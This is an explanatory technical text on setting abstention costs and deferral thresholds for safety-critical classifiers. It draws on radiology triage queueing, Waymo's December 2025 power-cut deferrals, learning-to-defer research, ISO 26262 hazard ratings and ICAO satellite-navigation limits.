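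Even with an ordinary driver, an average over all encounters can be misleading, because the system has to act only when the driver has not. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, the driver brakes early in 980. In the remaining 20, the driver brakes at the last moment in 10 and not at all in the other 10. The driver prevents 99% of the collisions overall, but only half of those still threatening when the system has to decide. The threshold should be 0.09, but a team that used the overall figure would set it at 0.83. (The difference may be smaller for SMIRK, which can act up to four seconds before a collision, when many attentive drivers are still about to brake.)

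Darkness can make a detector less reliable and more likely to be unsure, just when the driver is less likely to see a pedestrian. According to 110km.ru, more than three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in poor light, where NHTSA found current systems lacking. SMIRK's hazard ratings do not cover these conditions because its developers assumed clear daylight.

The comparison between the two systems is only weak evidence for a general rule, because they differed in much more than the driver's role. One is a simulated braking assistant and the other was a car that drove itself. A driverless car may also have a backup system that brakes independently, or it may slow down early enough that a late answer does little harm. In either case, abstaining could be less harmful than in an ordinary car with an inattentive driver.

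If a driverless car has neither, nobody can make up for a withheld detection. 110km.ru reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety sees an inconsistency in US policy. Officials are supporting driverless cars that use similar braking technology, while giving manufacturers of ordinary cars more time because that technology has not progressed as expected.

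## What does abstention cost when an urgent case waits for a person?

When a model defers an urgent case to a person, the case still gets an answer, but it comes later. The abstention cost is then mainly the harm that the delay does. If each minute of delay does harm $h$, and deferring makes the case wait $w$ minutes longer, the cost is

$$C_r=h\,w,$$

plus the cost of the person's time. The harm per minute depends on how urgent the case is, and the extra minutes depend on how busy the people are. Deferring a stroke patient's scan can therefore cost much more at a busy hour than at a quiet one, while a healthy patient's scan can wait at little cost at either time.

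### Triage software in radiology

Radiologists usually read scans in order of arrival, unless a doctor asks for one immediately. Triage software checks each new scan for an urgent condition, such as bleeding in the brain or a stroke from a blocked artery, and moves suspected cases up the worklist. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the software changes only the order. According to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 such products over the past decade.

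If the software abstains, the scan keeps its normal place in the queue, just as it would if the software answered "absent", so a single threshold decides which scans move up. When the software withholds a correct "present", the patient loses the time that moving up would have saved.

### Harm from each minute of delay

Researchers have estimated the harm from delay for strokes in which a clot blocks a large artery. The main treatment is thrombectomy, in which doctors remove the clot through a tube inserted into an artery. *Time to Endovascular Treatment and Clinical Outcome in Acute Ischemic Stroke* pooled two trials with 423 such patients. Each 15-minute delay in starting treatment lowered a patient's probability of being able to live independently 90 days later by 2.3%. If the 2.3% means percentage points, each minute of delay leaves about 1.5 more patients in every 1,000 unable to live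 independently.

*A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* reports that an earlier pooled analysis of thrombectomy trials found a slower decline, with each hour of delay multiplying the odds of a better outcome by 0.84. The newer data give a factor of 0.92 for each 15 minutes, or about 0.72 per hour. The margins of error overlap, but the two estimates suggest that the harm per minute is uncertain by a factor of about two.

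The harm also differs between patients. The newer analysis found no significant link between delay and outcome in the 94 people whose clot was in a smaller branch of the artery. Some patients selected by brain imaging still benefit greatly from treatment 6 to 24 hours after the stroke. In one trial of such patients, 49% were independent after thrombectomy, compared with 13% without it. A single figure for all strokes would therefore overstate the harm of deferring some cases and understate it for others.

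These estimates compare patients who happened to receive treatment at different times. No one assigned the delays at random, so part of the difference may have other causes. *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy* adds that most of the data come from selected trial patients or well-equipped hospitals, and that researchers don't fully understand how much each stage of the delay contributes. Triage software affects only one of those stages, the one between arrival at hospital and treatment.

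### The wait for a single radiologist

How long a scan waits depends on the *load* $\rho$, the share of the radiologist's time that the work takes up. Suppose one radiologist takes 10 minutes on average to read a scan, and reading times follow an exponential distribution. Scans arrive at random, independently of each other. Let $W$ be the average wait in minutes before reading starts.

A new scan waits for all the scans ahead of it, including the one on the radiologist's screen. If there are $L$ of these on average, then $W=10L$. (With exponential reading times, the scan on the screen still needs 10 more minutes on average, however long the radiologist has already spent on it.) A general result called Little's law says that the average number of scans present is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. Here the arrival rate is $\rho/10$ per minute, and each scan stays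 for $W+10$ minutes, so $L=(\rho/10)(W+10)$. Substituting this into $W=10L$ gives $W=\rho(W+10)$, and therefore

$$W=\frac{10\,\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

At 50% load the average wait is 10 minutes, and at 90% it is 90 minutes. The wait rises steeply because a radiologist with little spare time takes a long time to catch up after a chance run of arrivals or a few slow cases. An extra 0.3 scans an hour adds about 2 minutes to the average wait at 50% load, but 100 minutes at 90%.

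### How much time a flag saves

FDA researchers use queues of this kind to estimate the benefit of triage software. In the main example of *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan, and 10% of the scans show the urgent condition. The software flags 95% of the scans with the condition and 11% of those without it, which are the average rates for 82 cleared products. The radiologist interrupts other work to read a flagged scan.

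With these figures, the software flags a share $f=0.194$ of all scans. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of $10f\rho/(1-f\rho)$ minutes for a flagged scan and $10/[(1-f\rho)(1-\rho)]-10$ for an unflagged one:

| Load | Wait without software | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged | Extra wait from not being flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 min | 1 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| 50% | 10 min | 1 min | 12 min | 11 min |
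| 80% | 40 min | 2 min | 49 min | 47 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 2 min | 111 min | 109 min |

The last column is the $w$ in the cost formula. If each minute of waiting causes 1.5 more patients per 1,000 to lose their independence, then failing to flag treatable strokes causes about 17 per 1,000 to lose it at 50% load, 73 at 80% and 167 at 90%. The abstention cost for the same patient and software is therefore about ten times as high at 90% load as at 50%.

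The absolute figures are probably too high for most hospitals. They are based on the assumptions that each minute of waiting for the radiologist delays treatment by a minute, and that the harm per minute stays constant for almost two hours. A doctor who suspects a stroke can also ask for an immediate reading, and that scan skips the queue whether or not the software flags it.

At 80% load, the average saving is 36 minutes across all patients with the condition, including the 5% whom the software misses. The 2024 analysis by Thompson and colleagues gives the same figure in its detailed results, but gives about an hour for that load elsewhere in the text.

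### The scans that move down

The software doesn't save the radiologist any time. At 80% load, the average wait over all scans is 40 minutes with or without it. Flagged scans wait less, and the others average 49 minutes. A patient whose scan the software fails to flag therefore waits longer, on average, than they would without it.

This also affects patients with urgent conditions that the software doesn't look for. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a worklist at 80% load, where each scan took 30 minutes to read and the software flagged only strokes from blocked arteries. The software saved stroke patients the most time when it flagged about 20% of the scans without a stroke. At that setting, patients with bleeding on the surface of the brain waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the software. With many more false alarms, this delay grew to about 50 minutes, and the software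 saved stroke patients less time.

Adding a second program for the bleeding also shortened those patients' waits, with little effect on stroke patients. But each program delays patients whose condition has no program. The hospital must also decide whether all flagged scans share one queue or the most urgent condition goes first. Compared with a shared queue, putting strokes first shortened waits for stroke patients but lengthened them for patients with bleeding.

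A false alarm therefore does more harm as the load increases, just as a missed flag does. If every scan takes equally long to read, moving a flagged scan up delays the other scans by as many minutes in total as it saves. Moving it up is worthwhile if it is more likely to be urgent than the scans it displaces, or if its condition does more harm per minute of delay. A longer queue increases both the time saved and the delay to other scans, so the best threshold for flagging may change little with the load, even though the cost of abstaining rises steeply.

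### What hospitals have measured

The strongest evidence on treatment times comes from *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, a randomized trial that introduced stroke-detection software group by group and included 243 thrombectomy patients. Treatment started 11 minutes sooner with the software. At the rate above, this would leave about 17 more patients in every 1,000 independent, but the trial was far too small to detect such a difference in independence.

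Other studies compare a hospital before and after it installed the software, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the result. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a group of stroke patients whose thrombectomy began 23 minutes sooner after arrival than under standard care. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment, comparing 84 patients before installation with 138 after. Its listed affiliations include the software's maker, Viz.ai.

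For bleeding in the brain, the reported savings vary widely. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites a result from emergency settings in which the average time to a report fell from 75 to 69 minutes. The review that cites the stroke result also describes a hospital where the median time to detection fell from 512 minutes to 19. One likely reason is how long scans waited before the software was introduced. If radiologists already read emergency scans quickly, moving a scan up the list can't save much time.

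Results for blood clots in the lungs are just as mixed. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, list one earlier study with a saving of 12 minutes and two with savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could easily be due to chance. For clots that radiologists find on scans done for another reason, one hospital's median time to a report fell from more than five days to about two and a half hours, but another hospital found no significant change.

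To test whether workload explains these differences, the team, from the FDA and the University of Chicago, examined 11,252 scans at one hospital. These are the average times from scan to first report for patients who had a clot:

| | Before software | With software | Saving (95% confidence interval) | Saving predicted by queueing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
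| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The model assumes three radiologists. Given the study's figures for arrivals and reading times, they would be busy about 95% of the time during working hours and 64% at other times. This fits the theory well, since the software saved a lot of time only when the load was high.

The agreement is less convincing than it looks because the researchers did not know how many radiologists were available at any moment. The hospital's radiologists estimated three or four. With four, the load in working hours would be about 71%, and the model would predict almost no saving. The study also excluded about a third of the original scans because their recorded times showed the report finished before the scan. The period with the software began around December 2019, so it covers the first two years of the Covid-19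 pandemic, which may have changed the workload in other ways.

The queueing model also assumes that the software doesn't affect how long a radiologist spends on a scan, although a false alarm might take longer to rule out. It predicts long-run averages at a constant load. If the worklist is empty in the morning, the average wait for a single radiologist at 90% load would take days to reach the predicted 90 minutes. The model also assumes that cases arrive independently, which is wrong when one event produces many cases at once.

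### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. The Cyprus Mail reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stood at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing, which is a form of deferral. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in "a concentrated spike", the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

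City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 known cases of cars stopped in intersections, some of which allegedly blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo said about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide. The Cyprus Mail reported a fleet of more than 2,500 in December, which works out to about one person for every 36 cars. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once, but Waymo said requests overwhelmed the system on the night of the power cut.

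CBS News also gives another explanation, that the power cut took down the 5G mobile network and the cars lost contact with Waymo. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but regulators required them to have one.

More staff would have helped if requests reached the staff and then waited, but not if the requests or the replies never got through. In that case, the cars needed a safe action they could take alone. Both problems may have occurred, since a power cut can increase requests and weaken the network at the same time. Records of when each car sent its request, when the staff received it and when the reply arrived would show how much each problem contributed.

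In either case, the cost of abstaining rose just when the cars were abstaining more often. An abstention cost estimated on ordinary days would have been too low for that evening, because it would have been based on quick replies.

### Why a backlog grows

The formula for the average wait applies only when the load is below 100%. If requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, the backlog grows until the surge ends. In an invented example, the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. For 15 minutes, a power cut raises the rate to 30. The backlog grows by 10 a minute and reaches 150, so the next car to ask waits 7.5 minutes. After the rate returns to normal, the staff need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

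Over the hour that includes this surge, the average load is only 75%. A company that planned its staffing from hourly averages would think it had plenty of capacity.

The longer wait also changes when a car should ask. If the person always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would cause, exceeds $hw$. Suppose a reply normally takes 10 seconds, and asking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.1%. If the reply takes 7.5 minutes, 45 times as long, that threshold rises to 4.5%. It would be higher still if a stopped car did more harm per minute in heavy traffic.

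A car's own wait can also be much shorter than the total delay its request causes. The first car to ask in the surge gets an answer almost at once. But its request takes up staff time, so until the backlog clears half an hour later, it is one car longer than it would otherwise have been. The request therefore adds about 30 minutes of waiting in total, nearly all of it for other cars.

### How Waymo changed its cars

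After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This can reduce requests in two ways. A car that knows about a power cut has better evidence that the signal is off, and not just hard to see, so it can be more confident in treating the intersection as a four-way stop. Waymo could also let cars cross with less confidence during an outage, because asking takes longer then.

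Better evidence can reduce both requests and errors, but lowering the threshold shortens waits at the risk of some extra errors. Waymo's account doesn't separate these effects or give an error rate for crossings without confirmation, so it is hard to judge how much risk the change adds.

During the outage, Waymo also told its cars to pull over and park. Parking reduces the harm from each minute of waiting for an answer, not the length of the wait, because a parked car doesn't block an intersection.

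Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, favour extra permit requirements for large fleets. Backup staff would shorten the queue after a surge of requests, but they could not help a car that had lost its connection.

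### Deferral rules that count the queue

Research on *learning to defer* studies how a system can learn which cases to pass to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) takes the queue for human experts into account when deciding whether to defer. In its setup, a language model answers questions that arrive one at a time, and the system can send a question to the experts, who are always right but can fall behind.

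When $b$ questions are already waiting, the system defers a new one if the probability that the model's answer is right is below

$$1-\frac{C_r(b)}{C_e}.$$

This is Chow's threshold with an abstention cost that depends on the backlog. That cost, $C_r(b)$, includes the expert's work and all the extra waiting, for this question and for later ones.

The formula is simplest for the last question of the day, because deferring it delays no later ones. Let $r$ be the cost of the expert's work and $k$ the cost of each round that a question waits. In each round, the experts finish one waiting question with probability $\mu$, so the new question takes $(b+1)/\mu$ rounds on average. The waiting charge starts one round after the deferral, which gives

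$$C_r(b)=r+k\left(\frac{b+1}{\mu}-1\right).$$

The second term is the cost per unit of time multiplied by the time waited, as in $hw$. In their main experiments, Saketos and colleagues set $C_e=1$, $r=0.25$, $k=0.03$ and $\mu=0.35$. The thresholds for the last question work out as follows:

| Questions already waiting | Abstention cost | Defer if the chance of a right answer is below |
|---|---|---|
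| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.82 | 18% |

If the model has a 60% chance of being right, the system should defer to a person when no questions are waiting but give the model's answer when two are.

In a simulation with artificial data, Saketos and colleagues varied how quickly the experts worked. The final answers were right 77% of the time when the experts had a 20% chance of finishing a waiting question in each round, and 99% of the time when they always finished one. The model alone would have been right 68% of the time. These percentages count every deferred question as correct, however late the answer came, so they would be too favourable for a case that can't wait.

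The team also tested their method on mathematics and medical questions, using three language models and three question sets. They compared it with methods that ignored the queue unless it was full, and measured avoidable cost, which is the cost above that of an ideal policy that knows the model's true accuracy. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the methods that ignored the queue had 24 to 450 times as much avoidable cost as the best version that considered it. In the ninth, the model was right about 95% of the time, so the system rarely deferred and the queue was almost always empty. The large differences depend on a shortage of experts, who could answer at most about 35% of the questions. When the experts could answer every deferred question immediately, considering the queue brought no benefit.

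A busy expert also makes it harder for the system to learn, because it can check the model's answer only after it defers the question and the expert answers it. In another simulation with 50,000 questions, raising the penalty for waiting a hundredfold reduced the number of expert answers from about 25,000 to 11,000. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy on a certain kind of answer, it may stop deferring those answers and never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues reduce this risk by using a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy until enough expert answers are available.

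Their model assigns the same waiting cost $k$ to every question, so a delay counts the same for a stroke as for a routine scan. In a hospital, $k$ would have to depend on the suspected condition, and the order of the queue would matter too. The system in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) decides which cases to send for human review and which of those the reviewers take first.

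## How can a hazard analysis set the cost for each operating state?

State-dependent thresholds require a set of costs for each operating state. Engineers who build safety-critical systems already use hazard analysis to study what happens when a part fails in a given situation. With a few additions, the same analysis can supply an abstention cost for each state, or a limit on how often the model may abstain there.

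For road vehicles, the usual method is the Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment in ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety. Analysts give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, or label it QM (quality management) if it needs no special safety management (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). The level determines how rigorously developers must work. For example, the standard highly recommends a reduced but safe mode of operation at levels C and D, and an independent parallel backup at level D.

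Abstention does not fit this standard well, because the standard's definition of a hazard covers only harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". A model that abstains in accordance with its reject rule is not malfunctioning. Salay and colleagues want a broader definition, mainly to include drivers who trust automation too much. They also conclude that faults in a learned component can cause only one type of failure, an incorrect output. A reject option adds a second type, no output. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, so a team could analyse abstention under that standard.

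### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 rates each hazard in three ways:

- *Severity* is how badly people could be hurt. It runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate) and S2 (severe, but survival is probable) to S3 (survival is uncertain, or the injuries are fatal).
- *Exposure* is how common the driving situation is. E2 means less than 1% of operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%. E1 is for very rare situations.
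- *Controllability* is how many drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm. C1 means at least 99% of them, C2 means 90% to 99%, and C3 means fewer than 90%.

A table in the standard converts the three classes into a level. Adding the class numbers gives the same results: a sum of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. A hazard in class S0 gets no level.

### The procedure

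The method has six steps, most of which safety engineers already follow:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. List the operating states | Established practice |
| 2. Apply "no output" in each state | Established for failures, proposed for deliberate abstention |
| 3. Trace the default action to its consequences | Established practice |
| 4. Rate severity, exposure and controllability | Established practice |
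| 5. Do the same for wrong outputs | Established practice |
| 6. Turn the comparison into a cost ratio or a limit on abstentions | Proposed |

The list of states should separate situations in which a missing answer has different consequences. Rain, for example, matters if it lengthens the braking distance or makes it harder for the driver to see.

ISO 26262 does not include the last step. It uses the ratings to decide how carefully to develop a component, but a reject rule depends on how the harm from abstaining compares with the harm from each kind of error.

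### A pedestrian detector in three states

All the numbers in this example are invented. A car uses the same pedestrian detector while parking itself at walking pace, in city traffic with an attentive driver, and in city traffic with no driver. If the detector abstains while parking, the car pauses and looks again. In city traffic, it sounds an alert and keeps driving.

As before, a collision with a pedestrian at city speed has a harm of 20. The expected cost is the harm multiplied by the chance that nobody avoids it:

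| State and output | Harm | Chance that nobody avoids it | Expected cost | Rating | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parking** | | | | | |
| Missed detection | 2 | 50% | $M=1$ | S1, E3, C3 | A |
| False alarm | 0.1 | 100% | $F=0.1$ | S0 | None |
| Abstention, pedestrian present | 2 | 1% | $a_1=0.02$ | S1, E3, C1 | QM |
| Abstention, no pedestrian | 0.02 | 100% | $a_0=0.02$ | S0 | None |
| **City, attentive driver** | | | | | |
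| Missed detection | 20 | 25% | $M=5$ | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| False alarm | 5 | 20% | $F=1$ | S2, E4, C3 | C |
| Abstention, pedestrian present | 20 | 5% | $a_1=1$ | S3, E4, C2 | C |
| Abstention, no pedestrian | 0.05 | 100% | $a_0=0.05$ | S0 | None |
| **City, no driver** | | | | | |
| Missed detection | 20 | 100% | $M=20$ | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| False alarm | 5 | 20% | $F=1$ | S2, E4, C3 | C |
| Abstention, pedestrian present | 20 | 100% | $a_1=20$ | S3, E4, C3 | D |
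| Abstention, no pedestrian | 0 | n/a | $a_0=0$ | S0 | None |

Abstaining costs less than a missed detection when an attentive driver is present, because the alert helps the driver react. If there is no driver, nobody hears the alert, so abstaining has the same effect as answering "absent".

The two-threshold formulas then give a rule for each state. The last row shows what happens if the driverless car slows down gently instead of sounding an alert, assuming that this lowers $a_1$ to 3 and raises $a_0$ to 0.1:

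| State | $a_1/M+a_0/F$ | Say "absent" below | Say "present" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.22 | 0.020 | 0.80 |
| City, attentive driver | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.49 |
| City, no driver, alert only | 1 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| City, no driver, slows down | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.23 |

At a posterior of 0.30, the detector should abstain while parking or with an attentive driver, but answer "present" when there is no driver.

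The analysis also shows how much a better default action lowers the expected cost. At a posterior of 0.10, if abstaining only triggers an alert in the driverless car, the best choice is to brake, at an expected cost of 0.90. If abstaining makes the car slow down instead, the expected cost of abstaining is 0.39.

A team can set a limit on abstentions instead of a cost. Suppose it tolerates one collision due to abstention per 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian. Let $u$ be the share of abstentions in which nobody avoids the harm. The detector may then abstain in at most $0.00001/u$ of these encounters. The limit is 1 in 1,000 for parking, 1 in 5,000 with an attentive driver and 1 in 100,000 for the driverless car that only sounds an alert. If that car slows down instead, the limit is 1 in 15,000.

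Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a similar chain of reasoning. They combine a HAZOP with a quantitative fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into its causes, and derive requirements for a learned component from a safety target for the whole system. They suggest deciding how much risk is tolerable by comparing the system with human performance or with systems that don't use machine learning, but caution that there are no fixed answers yet. Their reliability measure is the probability of misclassifying a random input, so a team would need another measure for withheld answers.

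### Integrity and continuity in aviation

Satellite navigation for aircraft already has separate limits on wrong and missing answers. A receiver may give a wrong position or become unable to give a usable one, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets a limit for each. Both limits depend on the phase of flight.

In an older guidance document, ICAO defines *integrity* as a measure of the trust users can place in the information, including the system's ability to warn them when they should not use it. *Continuity* is the system's ability to work without unscheduled interruptions during an operation.

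Receivers that use correction signals calculate a protection level, which is a cautious upper estimate of the position error. They alert the pilot if the protection level exceeds the *alert limit* for the current phase of flight. This works like a reject rule with a state-dependent threshold. A protection level of 500 metres is acceptable in cruise but triggers an alert on a precision approach.

A receiver can also withhold a correct position. It issues one type of alert when too few well-placed satellites are in view to detect a faulty satellite. ICAO notes that the position may still be accurate, but the pilot must not rely on it for the final approach.

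*Annex 10* (2018), ICAO's standard for radio navigation aids, gives these figures for cruise and for a Category I precision approach, in which instruments can guide an aircraft down to about 60 metres above the runway:

| | Cruise | Category I approach |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 3.7 km, or 7.4 km over oceans and in quiet continental airspace | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | None | 10 to 35 m |
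| Maximum time to alert | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Integrity: chance of an undetected error beyond the limit | 1 in 10 million per hour | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Continuity: chance of an unexpected loss of service | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |

The approach has much tighter limits on the size of an error and the time to alert. But its continuity limit is looser than it looks. Over a full hour, 8 in a million per 15 seconds adds up to about 2 in 1,000, nearly 20 times the loosest limit for cruise. (An actual approach takes only a few minutes, so the risk per approach is much lower.)

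This makes sense because the default action for a pilot who loses guidance on this kind of approach is to climb away, a normal manoeuvre that pilots also use when they can't see the runway. ICAO's guidance material therefore describes the loss as an "operational efficiency issue, not a safety issue". ICAO applies this reasoning to Category I and less precise approaches, but not to approaches that continue lower in worse visibility.

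In cruise, the continuity limit varies by a factor of 10,000. *Annex 10* explains that the limit depends on traffic density, the complexity of the airspace and the availability of other navigation aids. In busy airspace, one failure can affect many aircraft at once, much as the San Francisco power cut affected many robotaxis.

In practice, continuity is also the more flexible requirement. In its *Report on Aviation and Drones*, EUSPA, the EU's space agency, takes its requirements from the same ICAO table. EUSPA reports that EGNOS, Europe's satellite correction service, meets ICAO's standards except for continuity, where it has waivers. It adds that some performance requirements may come from business needs rather than safety.

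The precedent supports separate limits for each state, but its numbers do not apply to a pedestrian detector. Engineers can model how satellite geometry and the atmosphere affect a position estimate, but they have no comparably reliable model of how a neural network will behave on an unfamiliar image.

### The valet-parking study

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) is the closest published attempt to use a hazard analysis while a learned system is running. Its case study is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. A neural network detects obstacles, and the car brakes if one is too close.

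Their main example is the danger of hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They traced the events that lead to this hazard and those that follow it, and listed the conditions that affect each one. For example, fog, rain and lighting affect whether the detector sees an obstacle, and a wet road affects braking. Speed affects detection, braking and the collision itself. They gave each condition measurable ranges, such as 0 to 31 km/h for low speed, and arranged the causes in a fault tree.

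They then converted the fault tree into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. Each event in the tree became a variable. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. The network also includes how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how uncertain the model is, and how well it performed in tests. The researchers measure the model's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the neural network and seeing how much its output changes.

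While the car is driving, the system enters the current weather, road type and speed into the network, which calculates a confidence score. Unlike a simple fault tree, which multiplies the probabilities of two failures that must happen together, a Bayesian network can account for a shared cause. Suppose it is foggy 10% of the time, and a camera fails to see an obstacle in 1% of cases in clear weather and 20% in fog. A backup sensor fails in 2% of cases in clear weather and 30% in fog. Multiplying the average failure rates gives a 0.14% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is 0.62%, because both fail more often in fog. A Bayesian network gives the correct figure if it includes fog as a direct cause of both failures.

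The researchers demonstrated the system in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it produced confidence scores as the weather changed. They did not report whether low scores predicted missed pedestrians, or compare the scores with a simpler measure of uncertainty. The study therefore shows that a system can compute live scores from a hazard analysis, but not that the scores make a car safer.

Some of the published results also need checking. The researchers used decision trees to learn from simulations which conditions are safe, but two of the rules they print conflict. Both rules have the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle, yet one puts a car at 60 km/h in dry weather outside the safe conditions and the other puts it inside.

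The confidence score also doesn't measure the cost of abstaining. The same score of 0.7 could lead the detector to abstain in a car park but answer in fast traffic, depending on the consequences of abstaining and answering in each setting. To set a threshold, a team would also need to know what the car does when the detector abstains, how likely each outcome is, and how much harm each outcome would cause.

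### Ranks are not quantities

Severity classes only rank injuries. S3 is worse than S1, but the standard does not specify that it is three times as bad. The levels have the same limitation. In the invented example, a missed detection while parking and an abstention with an attentive driver both have an expected cost of 1, but the first is level A and the second is level C. Missed detections are level D in both city states, although their cost is four times as high without a driver.

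A team therefore needs the estimates behind the classes. Exposure and controllability classes have numerical ranges, but these are wide. For an attentive driver, C2 means failing to avoid the harm in 1% to 10% of cases, so $a_1$ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2, and the threshold for answering "present" anywhere from 0.83 down to 0.32.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, want to replace some of these judgements with probabilities. They note that ISO 26262 assumes rigorous development makes the remaining risk acceptable, without explicitly estimating how likely software is to fail. They propose to calculate an upper bound on a classifier's error rate and use it to work out the probability of a hazard, which must stay below a tolerable rate.

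Kaindl and Kramer also suggest giving each operating state its own error probability, much as engineers assign hardware different failure rates at different temperatures. But they acknowledge that the error bounds available in 2020 were orders of magnitude away from measured error rates. Those bounds could help choose between models but were too loose to set a threshold. Even an exact error rate would not measure the harm an error does.

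### Counting exposure only once

Exposure helps a team decide which hazards to work on first, since a danger that arises every day usually deserves more attention than one that arises once a year. But once the car has identified which state it is in, the overall frequency of that state no longer matters, because multiplying all the state's costs by its frequency would leave the thresholds unchanged.

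The mistake matters when a team multiplies only some of the costs. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 1% of the driverless car's encounters with unclear objects. A team might reduce the cost of a missed detection from 20 to 0.2 because pedestrians are rare, which would raise the threshold for braking from 0.048 to 0.83. But the posterior probability already accounts for how rare pedestrians are, so the team would be counting their rarity twice, and the car would not brake even when the probability of a pedestrian was 80%.

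Frequencies do belong in the costs when they describe something the car can't observe. For example, the harm from a false alarm depends on whether another car is close behind. If the car has no rear sensor, the cost of braking should include the probability that another car is there. If a rear sensor shows an empty road, that cost should fall.

### When experts disagree

Experts may rate the same hazard differently. SMIRK's developers, for example, ranked false braking above a missed pedestrian because they expected drivers to compensate for a miss. Another team might not have expected this.

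The team can calculate how a disagreement between experts affects the classifier's decisions. Suppose one expert thinks that an attentive driver will respond to an alert in time in 95% of cases, and another thinks 80%. The first estimate gives $a_1=1$ and thresholds of 0.012 and 0.49. The second gives $a_1=4$ and thresholds of 0.048 and 0.19. The resulting rules differ only for posteriors between 0.012 and 0.048, or between 0.19 and 0.49. The disagreement hardly matters if few recorded images fall in these ranges, but if many do, the team has a good reason to measure how drivers respond.

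Measurement can show how often drivers brake after an alert, but it can't settle disagreements about how many false alarms are as bad as one injury.

### Putting a price on injury

Transport agencies routinely put a price on injuries when they decide which road improvements are worth their cost, but their figures are controversial. Many people object to pricing an injury, especially when the person at risk is a pedestrian and the people who save time are in the car.

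Some decisions don't require putting a value on the pedestrian's injury. A reject option is worthwhile when $a_1/M+a_0/F$ is less than 1. With an attentive driver, $a_1/M$ is a 5% chance of a collision divided by a 25% chance of the same collision, which is 0.2 however bad the collision is. The value assigned to the injury therefore doesn't affect whether the detector should ever abstain.

Raising the harm assigned to the collision from 20 to 40 lowers the threshold for answering "present" from 0.49 to 0.32 and the threshold for answering "absent" from 0.012 to 0.006. So the team has to weigh an injury to a pedestrian against needless braking and alerts, even if it never expresses the comparison in money.

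### Limits in place of a price

Another option is to set limits on errors or abstentions and avoid naming a cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek recommend considering this when errors and rejections have different units, such as injuries and minutes. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, they compare three ways to state the problem:

- Minimize the total cost, given a cost for each rejection.
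- Answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the average cost of errors among the answers below a limit.
- Make the average cost of errors among the answers as low as possible while answering at least a certain share of inputs.

They prove that all three lead to the same kind of threshold rule as Chow's, applied to the expected cost of an error. If many inputs lie at the threshold, the classifier may have to accept a random share of them to meet the limit exactly.

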